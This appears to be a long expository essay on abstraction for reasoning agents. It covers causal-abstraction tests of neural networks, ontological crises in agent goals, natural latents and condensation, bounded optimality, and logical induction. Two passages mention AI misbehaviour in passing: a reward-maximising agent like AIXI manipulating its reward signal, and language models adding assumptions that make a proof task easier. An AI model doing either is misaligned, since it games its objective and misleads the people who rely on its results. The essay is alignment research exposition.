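Total cholesterol is an example of a simplification that can fail. Doctors once treated it as a cause of heart disease, but trials of diets that changed it gave contradictory results. The total combines LDL, which Rubenstein and colleagues take to be harmful, and HDL, which they take to be protective. Suppose a person's risk score is LDL minus HDL, and one diet raises LDL by 20 while another raises HDL by 20. Both raise the total by 20, so in the high-level model they are the same intervention and must have the same effect. In the low-level model,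 the first raises the score by 20 and the second lowers it by 20, so no high-level model based on the total can match both. The total would still work if every available diet changed only LDL.

Whether one model is an exact transformation of another therefore depends on which interventions are allowed. In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) show that allowing too few can make the test worthless. Suppose two unrelated models each have a single certain outcome, and the only allowed intervention is to do nothing. If τ translates each outcome into the other, each model is an exact transformation of the other. Under their stricter definitions, the translation of states determines the translation of interventions, so the latter can't be chosen freely. The strictest, constructive abstraction, also gives each high-level variable its own group of low-level variables. Without this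 grouping, two models can agree under every intervention while leaving it unclear where the detailed model represents each high-level variable (*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, 2026).

### Can any network match any algorithm?

Researchers use causal abstraction to find which algorithm a trained neural network implements. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a small network with four inputs, each 0 or 1. Its algorithm compares the first two inputs, compares the last two, and then checks whether the two comparisons agree. Two of the network's internal units have equal values exactly when the first two inputs match. To confirm that these units carry the result of the first comparison, a researcher runs the network on one set of inputs, copies in the two units' values from another set, and checks that the output changes as it would in the algorithm.

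In larger networks, single units rarely correspond to single concepts. Researchers therefore look for an alignment map, a reversible function that turns a layer's activity into a new set of variables, and swap the values of those variables instead. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for it. Their main assumptions are that a layer's activity always preserves which input the network received, and that some activity in each layer would produce each possible output. An unrestricted map can then act as a lookup table and do the algorithm's work itself. It can identify the input from the activity, work out what the algorithm would do, and supply new activity that leads to the right output.

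The experiments went further than the theorem because they included language models that couldn't do the task, which was to name the person who receives something. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the answer is Juana. A flexible map perfectly matched an algorithm for this task to models with random weights. A linear map, which could only rotate or reflect the model's activity, came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained.

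Given that result, one could restrict the map to linear functions. This assumes that networks encode concepts linearly, and researchers have found some concepts that they don't. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps also allow false matches. For example, a language model might correctly follow "the key" with "is" and "the keys" with "are", and also have a unit that registers whether a sentence's subject is male or female but affects nothing else. A linear map can treat the diagonal between this unit and the direction that controls the verb as one variable. Copying that variable's value from a sentence about a woman into one about a man shifts the activity along the diagonal, and so partly along the direction that controls the verb. The sentence about the man may then continue with "are", as if the model made verbs agree with gender. The team found such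 false features in how real language models handle grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that passing the intervention test is necessary but not sufficient for a feature to be genuine.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this problem in 1988, when he argued that, under a loose enough mapping, every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton (a simple kind of computing machine). Geiger and colleagues argue that generalisation and prediction are the best way to investigate which maps to allow. The 2025 experiments by Sutter and colleagues support this. When the test sentences used names absent from the training sentences, the flexible map failed, as a lookup table would. Testing generalisation is probably the best check available, but it catches only some false matches, since flexible maps still worked on new sentences with familiar names.

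### Trust without the finer theory

Newtonian mechanics is a simpler model whose errors physicists know precisely. It gives a body of mass m and speed v a kinetic energy of ½mv². Relativity gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2\left(1 + \tfrac{3}{4}\,\frac{v^2}{c^2} + \dots\right)$$

where c is the speed of light, so at low speeds Newton's figure is too small by roughly three quarters of v²/c². For a rocket leaving Earth at 11 km/s, that is about one part in a billion. At half the speed of light, Newton's figure is 19% too small. An engineer can therefore trust the formula for rockets and should avoid it for particle accelerators. But the bound comes from relativity, and nobody could have calculated it in 1850.

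An agent without the finer theory can still rely on a record of tests. A pump with a 1% chance of breaking each hour has less than a 5% chance of surviving 300 hours. So an agent that has watched a pump run for 300 hours can be fairly confident that the hourly risk is below 1%, even if it knows nothing about seals. But a 1% risk is enough to halve the pump's value. To keep the error in value below 1% of the scale, the hourly risk has to be about one in 10,000, and showing this takes around 29,000 trouble-free hours. Thirty similar pumps could run for that many hours in total in six weeks. The result applies only to pumps like these, in similar conditions. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) makes this dependence explicit by ranking abstractions by their assumptions about the environment.

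Using a simpler model beyond the conditions in which it was tested requires an assumption about how its error grows. A physicist in 1850 could have argued that any relative error in ½mv² should be the same in both directions of travel and so, at low speeds, grow with the square of the speed. If measurements at 10 km/s had shown no error larger than one part in a million, the error at 1,000 km/s, a hundred times faster, should be at most 1%. The true figure is about eight parts in a million, so that limit would have held. Similar reasoning would have failed badly for air resistance, which rises steeply as an aircraft approaches the speed of sound.

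An agent can also find signs of a bad abstraction in its own data. Suppose that half the pumps have worn seals and the agent records only whether each pump is running. At first, 0.5% of the pumps break each hour. After 100 hours, many of the worn pumps have broken, and about 0.27% of the remaining pumps break each hour. A model with a single "running" state and a fixed risk can't produce this falling rate. The agent can infer that the state leaves out a difference that affects the risk, but not what that difference is.

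Astronomers faced the same ambiguity. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, they kept Newton's theory, inferred an unseen planet and found Neptune in 1846. Mercury strayed too, and some of them searched for another planet, Vulcan, which doesn't exist. Einstein showed in 1915 that the error was in Newton's theory.

So an agent can justify an abstraction under familiar conditions by testing it, but under new conditions it can justify the abstraction only as far as it can defend an assumption about the abstraction's error. Zhu's spacecraft would depend heavily on such assumptions, because nobody would have flown one before. A wrong assumption would have the same effect as the specification gap in verified software. Averaging over every finer theory it can think of would help the planner only if one of them is close to the truth.

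### Goals stated in a model that is later replaced

An agent can use a better theory to correct its predictions, but correcting its goals may be harder if they refer to things that exist only in the old theory. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it no longer has a definite way to tell which states meet its goal.

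AIXI avoids this problem because its goal concerns only the rewards it receives, which arrive through the same channel whichever model it uses. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and the reward signal is only a proxy for those effects that the agent might manipulate.

The alternative is to translate the goal. De Blanc's method looks for two maps, one from the new model's states to the old model's states and one back, that together let each model simulate the other as accurately as possible. The agent then scores a state in the new model by averaging the utilities of the matching old states.

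In the test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five places. No translation between the two models can be perfect, because crossing the corridor now takes four moves instead of three. The best of ten runs matched each end with the same end in the old model and split the middle place about evenly between the two old interior places. The right-hand end kept a utility of 1 and every other place had 0, as hoped.

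This goal was easy to translate because the agent could see when it had succeeded. Suppose the goal had been to stand in the second place from the left. The same map gives the new second place a utility of 1 and the middle place about 0.5. We can't tell from either model whether the person who set the goal wanted the agent exactly one step from the wall or a third of the way along. The method also becomes too slow for large models, and de Blanc calls it ad hoc.

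A goal best survives a change of model when the old model is a good abstraction of the new one. In Newton's physics, "fire both engines at the same moment" has a single meaning, but in relativity the meaning depends on the observer's motion. If the engines are 1,000 km apart, an observer travelling from one towards the other at 10 km/s will disagree with a stationary one by about a tenth of a microsecond, which is too little to matter for most missions. Over much larger distances and at much higher speeds, the disagreement could matter, and somebody would have to decide what the instruction was meant to achieve. Translating goals between models would be more reliable if good models of the same world tended to share their main variables, and research on natural latents and condensation looks for conditions under which they must.

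## Concepts that different reasoners would share

De Blanc's agent wanted to keep a region at a certain temperature, but it lost its definition of that goal when it gave up classical physics. The concept of temperature seems more durable, since physicists kept it through the change to quantum theory and people who know no physics have a rough version of it. Perhaps the world determines some concepts, so that any good reasoner would arrive at them.

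Different reasoners do seem to share concepts. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must already have a short list of things it might mean. Separately trained neural networks also tend to develop similar internal representations. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, take such facts as ample evidence that concepts converge in practice, though similar brains and similar training data could also explain them. The paper's main question is the mathematical one of when one reasoner can be sure that another shares its concept.

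### When translation is guaranteed

Alice and Bob are studying a container of gas. X₁ is the detailed state of one small region, and X₂ is the detailed state of another region some distance away. Alice and Bob agree on the probability of every combination of states, but each explains the pattern with a latent variable, a quantity that neither observes directly. Their latent variables may be completely different.

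A latent Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent once Λ is known:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

Temperature comes close to this. If the molecules in one region are fast, those in the other probably are too, but someone who already knows the temperature learns almost nothing about one region from the other.

A latent is redundant if each observable alone determines it, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Temperature is nearly redundant too, because either region gives a very precise reading of it. A latent that both mediates and is redundant is a natural latent.

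The theory measures errors in bits. The entropy H(Y) is roughly the number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions needed, on average, to find out Y. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. The redundancy error for each observable Xⱼ is H(Λ | Xⱼ), the entropy left in Λ once Xⱼ is known. The mediation error is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits used by encoding data for the wrong distribution, which here is the one that treats X₁ and X₂ as independent given Λ. With two observables, this error equals I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), the information that each still carries about the other once Λ is known.

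The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Suppose that Bob's latent mediates, Alice's is redundant, and some value of Bob's still allows Alice's to be either "hot" or "cold". Given Bob's value, the two regions are independent, so there is some chance that the first indicates "hot" while the second indicates "cold". But each region always gives Alice's value correctly, so they can't disagree. Bob's value must therefore leave only one possibility for Alice's. In the approximate case, Bob's latent Λ leaves a limited amount of uncertainty about Alice's latent Λ′:

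$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \varepsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$$

So if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of whatever mediator Bob uses. Wentworth and Lorell show that no other mediator gives her this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, because each trivially accounts for everything the two share. A latent that is a function of every mediator Bob could choose must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. If Alice and Bob both have natural latents, each latent determines the other. A natural latent is therefore unique apart from its labels, as *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024) had already shown.

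### Two thousand coin flips

Carol has a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The coin's bias mediates exactly between the two batches, since the flips are independent once the bias is known. The first batch's majority is nearly redundant, because the first batch determines it and the second leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. Most of that uncertainty comes from the roughly 6% of coins whose bias is within 0.03 of one half, where the majority could easily go either way. By the theorem, the bias determines the first batch's majority to within about 0.12 bits.

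Neither variable is a natural latent, though. The majority explains too little of what the two batches share. If 900 of the first 1,000 flips are heads, Carol should expect about 900 in the next batch, but she couldn't infer that from knowing only that most were heads. The batches share roughly 3.9 bits of information, and the majority accounts for about 0.9 of them. Carol can't recover the exact bias from either batch, because a thousand flips determine it only to within two or three percentage points. Rounding the bias more coarsely makes it easier to recover but worse at explaining what the batches share.

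The bias comes closer to meeting a weaker condition, which requires only that once Carol has seen one batch, the other gives her no new information about the latent. A mediator that meets this condition is a stochastic natural latent, while one that meets the original condition is a deterministic natural latent. The bias is still only approximately natural, because a second batch of equal size adds about half a bit of information about it, however large the batches are.

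The translation guarantee requires a deterministic natural latent, but stochastic ones are easier to find in data. It would therefore help to know that a good deterministic natural latent exists whenever a good stochastic one does. For example, temperature affects whether a bathroom mirror is foggy and whether the person in front of it has goose pimples. Neither sign reveals the exact temperature. But if both change at about the same temperature, "above or below that point" is a latent that either sign nearly determines.

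### A conjecture and its proofs

In general, the conjecture is that there is some constant C such that, for any two observables X and Y and any latent Λ, one can find a deterministic latent Γ with

$$H(\Gamma|X) + H(\Gamma|Y) + I(X;Y|\Gamma) \le C\,\big[\,I(\Lambda;X|Y) + I(\Lambda;Y|X) + I(X;Y|\Lambda)\,\big]$$

The left side adds up the deterministic errors of Γ, and the right side adds up the stochastic errors of Λ. In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof. In August they announced a proof of a similar bound, with a constant of 9, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (∃ means "there exists"), and closed the bounty.

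Their proof first replaced the latent with a random substitute drawn from only one of the observables. This step, called resampling, made one redundancy condition hold exactly. They then improved the substitute until no error could fall without another rising. At that point, they could merge all of its values that implied the same probabilities for an observable, which gave a deterministic latent.

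The resampling step relied on an earlier theorem that resampling increases the errors by only a limited factor. The proof of that theorem scaled down most of the probabilities in two distributions until the differences between the distributions were tiny, then dropped the later terms of a series. But the probabilities shrank along with the differences, so the relative differences stayed the same and the dropped terms didn't become negligible.

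Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found the mistake after spending about 20 hours working through the proof, which they had hoped to improve. One of them spent a day looking for a numerical error in the code before accepting that the counterexample was real. With Lorell's help, they strengthened the counterexample so that the supposedly bounded factor grew without limit.

This refuted the step but not the conjecture. Gillen and Harwood (2026), in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, searched for a counterexample to the conjecture itself. When X and Y had two values each, the best deterministic latent had at most about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. With three values each, the largest reliable ratio was about 1.79.

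They also tried to prove the conjecture using three simple latents that are always available: a constant, a copy of X and a copy of Y. If no stochastic latent could do much better than the best of these, the conjecture would follow. A reader described a case where one does much better. Suppose two receipts carry the same long order number, and each also has its own random code, equally long. The order number is an exact natural latent. But a constant fails to explain the shared number, and a copy of either receipt includes a code that can't be worked out from the other. Gillen and Harwood guessed that an automated theorem prover might settle the question in a year or two.

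Lorell published a proof seven months later, in August 2026, after about a month of work with language models. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and covers any two observables with finitely many values. Its constant is 1,771, which Claude Fable soon lowered to 698 and later work lowered to 96. Another contributor found that the constant must be at least 1.948, so the searches that stopped at 1.82 had missed harder cases.

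There could still have been a specification gap, because language models sometimes add assumptions that make their task easier. But somebody had already written the conjecture in Lean, independently and without AI. That person closed most of the gap by connecting Lorell's proof to the earlier version with a small amount of extra code and running it through a checker that is harder to fool than the standard one.

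Lorell gave no prose version of the proof and had not gone over its details carefully. The proof establishes that the conjecture is true, so others can stop looking for counterexamples and build on the result. It doesn't explain why the conjecture is true or show how to find the deterministic latent. The constant is also too large for most uses. For Carol's coin, the bias has a total stochastic error of about 1 bit. Even a constant of 96 allows a deterministic error of about 96 bits, whereas a latent that never varies would miss only the 3.9 bits that the batches share. A constant of 2 would lower the limit to about 2 bits, which would be informative because it is below 3.9.

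A stronger version of the result, which one participant wanted, is false. It would require the deterministic latent to mediate at least as well as the stochastic one, instead of counting all the errors together. Claude Opus 5 produced a counterexample. Let X be a fair coin flip and Y a noisy copy of it, and let the stochastic latent reveal X one time in a hundred, at random, and otherwise stay blank. This latent mediates slightly better than a constant latent, with only a hundredth of the redundancy error of a full copy of X. A deterministic latent that mediates any better than a constant one must have at least the full copy's redundancy error. If the stochastic latent reveals X one time in a million, the ratio between the two errors is a million, so no constant factor can bound the ratio in general.

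### Many concepts at once

A natural latent is a single variable that a set of observables shares. Most situations have several such variables, each shared by a different subset of the observables. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) gives every latent a scope, the set of observables it helps explain.

In a simple example, 36 points on a map form four clusters, and the clusters form two groups. If all the clusters have the same shape, the scope of that shape is all 36 points. The scope of a group's centre covers only the points in that group, that of a cluster's centre covers only the points in that cluster, and that of each point's remaining random offset covers only that point.

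Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains the theory with an information desk. Visitors ask about one or more points, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The notebooks have to contain enough to reconstruct those points, and the score is the amount of text fetched. For a set A of points, it is

$$\text{score}(A) = \sum_{S\,:\,S \cap A \neq \varnothing} H(\Lambda_S \mid \text{latents with wider scope than } S) \;\ge\; H(X_A)$$

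where Λ_S is the latent with scope S. Each notebook counts only for what it adds to those with all of its tags and more. The score can never be lower than the entropy of the answers, H(X_A), and a condensation is perfect if the two are equal for every set A.

In a smaller map, a fair coin puts three points together in either the left or the right cluster, and each point then takes one of two positions there at random. The map contains 4 bits, one for the cluster and one for each point's position. If each notebook describes one point in full, the clerk must read 4 bits to answer a question about two points, although the answer contains only 3, because both notebooks record the cluster. Moving the cluster to its own notebook, tagged with all three points, reduces this to 3 bits. For every other question, the clerk also reads exactly as many bits as the answer's entropy, so this condensation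 is perfect.

The condensation is perfect because any one point reveals the cluster. Suppose instead that each point has a 10% chance of landing in the other cluster. One point then leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the coin flip, so answering a question about that point takes 0.47 bits more than necessary. Answering a question about all three takes only 0.14 bits more than necessary, since together they reveal the cluster more reliably. In a perfect condensation, each observable has to determine every latent that contributes to it, and the latents may depend on one another only through those with wider scope.

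Other models of the 36 points can predict them equally well and still score badly. For example, a model could predict each point from all the earlier ones, as a language model predicts words. Answering a question about the first ten points would then take no more notes than necessary, but answering one about the last point alone would take the notes on all 36. A model that generates the whole map from one long list of random numbers is efficient only when the visitor wants the whole map.

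Eisenstat proved that perfect condensations of the same observables agree, in that each of Alice's latents is a function of Bob's latent with the same scope and his latents with wider scope, and vice versa. For example, Alice might record a cluster's centre as a position on the map while Bob records its distance and direction from the group's centre. Each can work out what the other wrote by also looking at the group's notebook. When the scores are only nearly perfect, latents with a similar scope can contain some of the information about a concept, so recovering one of Alice's notebooks under the theorem may require a few more of Bob's.

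Natural latents are a special case of condensation. A natural latent tagged with all the observables, together with one further latent for each observable's own details, forms a perfect condensation. No latent in it has wider scope than the natural one. If Bob builds a condensation from his natural latent in the same way, then each natural latent is a function of the other by the agreement theorem, which is the uniqueness result again.

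Some data can't be condensed well. One example is two independent random bits and a third that records whether they differ. Any two of the three are unrelated, but all three together contain only 2 bits of information. If each bit has its own notebook, a visitor who asks about everything must read 3 bits. If the first two notebooks are also tagged with the third bit, the third notebook is unnecessary, but a visitor who asks only about the third bit must then read 2 bits instead of 1.

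The desk is also rather artificial, because shared notebooks reduce the text retrieved only when visitors ask several questions at once. If each visitor asked one question, the library that minimized retrieved text would have a separate notebook for every answer and no common concepts. Demski suggests that counting stored text as well as retrieved text would make shared notebooks worthwhile again, but nobody has worked out such a theory.

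### What the reasoners must already share

Either theory applies only if Alice and Bob divide the world into the same observables. Carol's coin gives good results because each observable is a batch of 1,000 flips. Two single flips share only 0.08 bits of information, so someone who compared single flips would have little use for the concept of bias.

An experiment with GPT-2, an early language model, showed the same dependence. It used condensation to score features of the model, with positions in the text as the observables. On the openings of children's stories, some features saved bits, including one for "once upon a time there was a". On random 12-token windows from the web, no method of finding features did noticeably better than storing each token separately. Ordinary text could still have shared concepts, but they don't stay at fixed positions. The experiment did not test whether two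 good condensations agree.

Demski prefers to think of the observables as questions that matter to the reasoner, because dividing up observations already imposes some concepts. On that reading, the world determines which concepts suit a given set of questions, but it doesn't determine the questions themselves. Eisenstat is also wary of the idea that there is one correct way to represent the world.

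The reasoners also have to make the same predictions. If Bob is certain that Carol's coin is fair, the two batches are independent in his model and he needs no latent, so Alice's "mostly heads" has no counterpart there. A scientist can expect a natural latent to survive a change of theory only where the old theory's predictions were right. De Blanc's agent could look for temperature in its quantum model if the old and new theories gave the same probabilities for the states of two regions of gas.

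Even when reasoners agree on both, there may be no good natural latent. An exact one exists only if the observables are independent given something that each of them determines with certainty, and a little noise is enough to prevent this. Two sensors that each report "yes" half the time and agree 89% of the time share half a bit of information. In Gillen and Harwood's calculations, the best deterministic latent for such a pair has an error of about half a bit, no better than having no latent. Temperature does much better because every region contains an enormous number of molecules. It is much less clear that information about health or fairness is repeated so many times in the world.

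Finally, the theorems guarantee that a translation exists, but not that anyone can carry it out. Bob's latent could be an encrypted record of the first region of gas. It would mediate perfectly and determine the temperature, but Alice would have to break the encryption to read it. Condensation has the same limitation, because its score counts only what the clerk has to fetch, not the time needed to work out the answer.

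## Calibrated beliefs with limited computing power

Alice might know exactly how Bob encrypted his record of the gas and still not know the temperature, because she hasn't had time to break the code. If she has to act today, she needs to assign probabilities to the possible results of the calculation and decide how much of the day to spend on it. Standard probability and decision theory don't help with either problem, because they assume that calculation takes no time.

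### How long to think

A van driver can take either of two roads. Today one takes 50 minutes and the other 60, but the driver doesn't know which is which. Guessing gives an average trip of 55 minutes. Checking the traffic takes 3 minutes and always reveals the faster road, for a total of 53. The statistician I. J. Good proposed a rule he called Type II rationality, which takes into account the time and effort spent thinking about a decision. By that rule the driver should check, because the trip is shorter on average even with the 3 minutes included.

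But comparing 53 with 55 also takes time. If the comparison takes the driver 4 minutes, guessing at once would have been quicker. The driver could first work out whether the comparison is worth making, but that calculation takes time too, and so does deciding whether to do it. Good's rule sets no point at which the driver should stop deliberating. The notes on the rule in CogSci Summaries, an online collection of research paper summaries, call it unrealistic because it requires perfect management of deliberation.

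Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, ranked programs instead of single decisions. They start from a machine M and a set of situations E. The value V of a program is how well things turn out on average when M runs it in those situations, including any delay that its thinking causes. A program is bounded optimal if no other program that M can run has a higher value:

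$$p^* = \arg\max_{p \,\in\, \text{programs for } M} V(p, M, E)$$

Suppose that the roads take 50 and 60 minutes on weekdays, as before, but 50 and 52 at weekends. Here are four programs the driver might follow, with average trip times in minutes:

| Program | Weekday | Weekend | Whole week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess | 55 | 51 | 53.9 |
| Always check | 53 | 53 | 53.0 |
| Spend a minute working out whether to check | 54 | 52 | 53.4 |
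| Check on weekdays, guess at weekends | 53 | 51 | 52.4 |

The last program is the best of the four, although it never considers whether thinking is worthwhile, because its designer settled that beforehand. The driver avoids the regress, but the designer has to search for the best program, and that search can be far harder than any decision the program will face. Russell and Subramanian completed the search for some simple kinds of agent. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* also defines a weaker target, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets this target if, when run on a machine that is faster by some fixed factor, it does at least as well on hard enough problems as the best program does on the original machine.

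Neither definition specifies how the program should work internally. An agent that plans will usually need probabilities, including for facts it could calculate but hasn't.

### A bet on a digit of π

A bookmaker offers an agent a ticket that pays a dollar if the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7. The agent knows how to calculate the digit but has only a second to decide. Ten cents looks like a sensible price, since there are ten possible digits.

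*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains why probability theory forbids this. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the digit is a 7", because anything implies a mathematical truth. If A implies B, the laws of probability require P(A) ≤ P(B), so the agent has to be at least as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit isn't a 7, the same laws require a probability of 0. The only permitted prices for the bet are therefore nothing and a dollar, and the agent can't tell which is right without doing the calculation. Bayes' rule doesn't help, because it is a rule for updating on observations and the agent has nothing left to observe.

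The usual defence of these laws is that a bookmaker can guarantee a loss for anyone who breaks them. By that test, the ten-cent price is irrational, because a bookmaker who has calculated the digit will always choose the winning side. But the test then implies that a reasoner is irrational whenever someone else has calculated more.

The philosopher Ian Hacking suggested in 1967 that a reasoner should have to respect an implication only after proving it. This is more realistic, but Garrabrant and colleagues object that it doesn't specify what the probabilities should be before the proof. An agent could assign 90% probability to "this digit is a 7" at many distant positions without contradicting anything it had proved.

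Daniel Garber connected the problem to scientific evidence in 1983. Astronomers had known about Mercury's odd orbit for decades when Einstein explained it, yet it counted as strong new support for his theory. A logically omniscient reasoner would already have taken the orbit into account. In 1915 people learned the logical fact that the theory implies the orbit, and ordinary probabilities can't change in response to a logical fact.

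### Beliefs as prices

Garrabrant and colleagues kept the bookmaker test but restricted who may bet. In their setting, each mathematical sentence has a share that is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner publishes a price for every share and has to buy or sell at that price. A price of 10 cents means the reasoner gives the sentence a 10% probability of being true.

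The reasoner learns facts from a slow stream of theorems. On day n, for example, the stream might contain everything that PA can prove in at most n characters. The reasoner's prices are supposed to become accurate well before the proofs arrive.

The bettors, called traders, are programs that place orders each day. The number of steps a trader can compute on day n must be polynomial in n, such as n² or n⁵ but not 2ⁿ. Its orders may depend on the prices so far, but only continuously, so a tiny change in a price never causes a large change in an order.

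Before the proofs are in, a trader's holdings have a value in each plausible world, meaning each way of calling sentences true or false that doesn't contradict the stream so far by the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and all plausible worlds, never falls below some fixed amount but can grow without limit. Without the lower limit, a trader could qualify by covering its losses with larger and larger bets. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits its prices.

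Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although PA can't prove this in general. Let φₙ be the sentence "the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n". PA can prove each φₙ separately by running the program, and the proof arrives on day 10n. A careless reasoner prices φₙ at 60 cents until then. One trader buys a share, waits for its proof, and then buys the sentence whose number matches the day:

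| Day | Trade | Lowest plausible net worth afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buys φ₁ for 60 cents | −60 cents |
| 10 | φ₁ pays a dollar; buys φ₁₀ for 60 cents | −20 cents |
| 100 | φ₁₀ pays a dollar; buys φ₁₀₀ for 60 cents | 20 cents |
| 1,000 | φ₁₀₀ pays a dollar; buys φ₁₀₀₀ for 60 cents | 60 cents |

After 10ᵏ days the trader's net worth is at least (40k − 60) cents. The trader never risks more than 60 cents and its winnings have no limit, so the careless reasoner isn't a logical inductor. The same strategy works against any price that keeps falling short of a dollar by some fixed amount. A logical inductor's price for φₙ on day n must therefore approach a dollar, even though the proof is still 9n days away.

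Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody ever settles. Suppose PA proves "A or B" but can prove neither A nor B. If A costs 20 cents and B costs 30, a trader can buy ten shares of each for 5 dollars. Once "A or B" appears in the stream, the holdings are worth at least 10 dollars in every plausible world. The trader only has to notice that the two prices add up to less than a dollar, and needs no opinion about A or B.

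### Prices that no trader can exploit

It isn't obvious that such prices exist, because traders respond to the prices and the right prices depend on the traders. For example, a sentence can mean "this sentence's price today is below 50 cents". A trader that bought it below 50 cents and sold it at 50 or above would profit at any price. The continuity rule excludes this trader. Under that rule, a trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must do neither at some price in between.

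The construction looks for that price. Let T(p) be the number of shares that a trader wants at price p, with sales counted as negative. Consider the adjustment

$$p \;\longrightarrow\; \max\big(0,\ \min(1,\ p + T(p))\big)$$

If T(p) = 2(0.7 − p), the trader buys 0.4 of a share at 50 cents, so the adjustment moves the price to 90 cents. At 70 cents it buys nothing, so the price doesn't change. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that even when a trader deals in many sentences at once, the adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader either doesn't trade a given sentence, buys it for a dollar or sells it for nothing, so it can't profit in any world. An exact fixed point may be impossible to write down, so the algorithm searches for prices close enough to one that the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, and its total gain never reaches a dollar.

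That deals with one trader, and there are infinitely many. The algorithm numbers them and lets trader k join on day k. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of 1 dollar, 2 dollars and so on, and shrinks any order that could take a copy's losses past its budget b in a plausible world. It then multiplies the copy's trades by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ and adds everything together into one large trader. The most that this large trader can ever lose is

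$$\sum_{k \ge 1} \sum_{b \ge 1} b \cdot 2^{-k-b} = 2 \text{ dollars}$$

If the trader in the table is number 3, its copy with a one-dollar budget runs at one-sixteenth of full size and makes 2.5 cents a round instead of 40. Those profits still add up without limit, so the large trader would exploit the market too. But the algorithm sets each day's prices so that the large trader can never make as much as a dollar. So no trader in the list can exploit these prices, and the list contains every polynomial-time trader.

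### What the criterion guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues listed 17 properties that a good reasoner about mathematics might have. They designed their algorithm to be computable and hard to exploit, which are two of those properties, and proved that ten more follow.

Every price converges, because if a price fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 infinitely often, a trader could keep buying low and selling high. The limiting prices are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability exactly, with 1 for every sentence that PA proves and 0 for every sentence that it refutes. Sentences that PA can neither prove nor refute have limiting prices strictly between 0 and 1.

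If a polynomial-time program can write down a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches a dollar as n grows, however long the proofs are. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy might have come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of the earlier ones.

The prices settle on the right frequency when there is no pattern to find. For example, the positions in a sequence of digits of π can grow so fast that no trader can calculate the digits in time. If no trader can predict the digits in any other way, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. This justifies the agent's offer to the bookmaker, at least as a long-run policy.

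Calibration is weaker than it sounds. Consider all the sentences priced near 80 cents on their own day. If the fraction that are true settles down, it settles at 80%, but it may not settle. Suppose sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, each block is either all true or all false, and nobody can predict which. The right price for each sentence is 50 cents. But if the block of 1,000 turns out true, at least 90% of the first 1,111 sentences were true, and the reasoner looks badly calibrated. If the next block is false, the reasoner will look just as badly calibrated in the other direction.

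*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account, adds that logical inductors can learn from observations as well as proofs. Given unlimited time, logical inductors predict at least as well as Solomonoff induction, the method inside AIXI. They also come to trust their own later prices, with some exceptions that matter for self-trust.

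### No deadline for being right

These guarantees concern the long run, and there is no general way to compute how long that is. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any margin and give a day after which the sentence's price stays within that margin of a dollar if the sentence is a theorem. One could then test whether a sentence is provable by searching for a proof while checking, for every margin, whether the price falls outside it after the given day. If the sentence is a theorem, the search finds a proof. If it isn't, its price converges to less than a dollar, so it eventually falls outside some margin. This would decide provability in PA, which no program can do, so the supposed program cannot exist.

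A logical inductor would also still meet the criterion if its prices on the first billion days, or on any other finite set of days, were replaced with arbitrary ones. So the criterion alone doesn't constrain the price of a particular sentence on a particular day.

The algorithm is also extremely slow. It tries one list of prices after another and tests each against every combination of truth values for the sentences it is considering. A hundred sentences have more than 10³⁰ combinations. Its designers say it isn't for practical use, but they hope it will inspire practical methods, as Solomonoff induction did.

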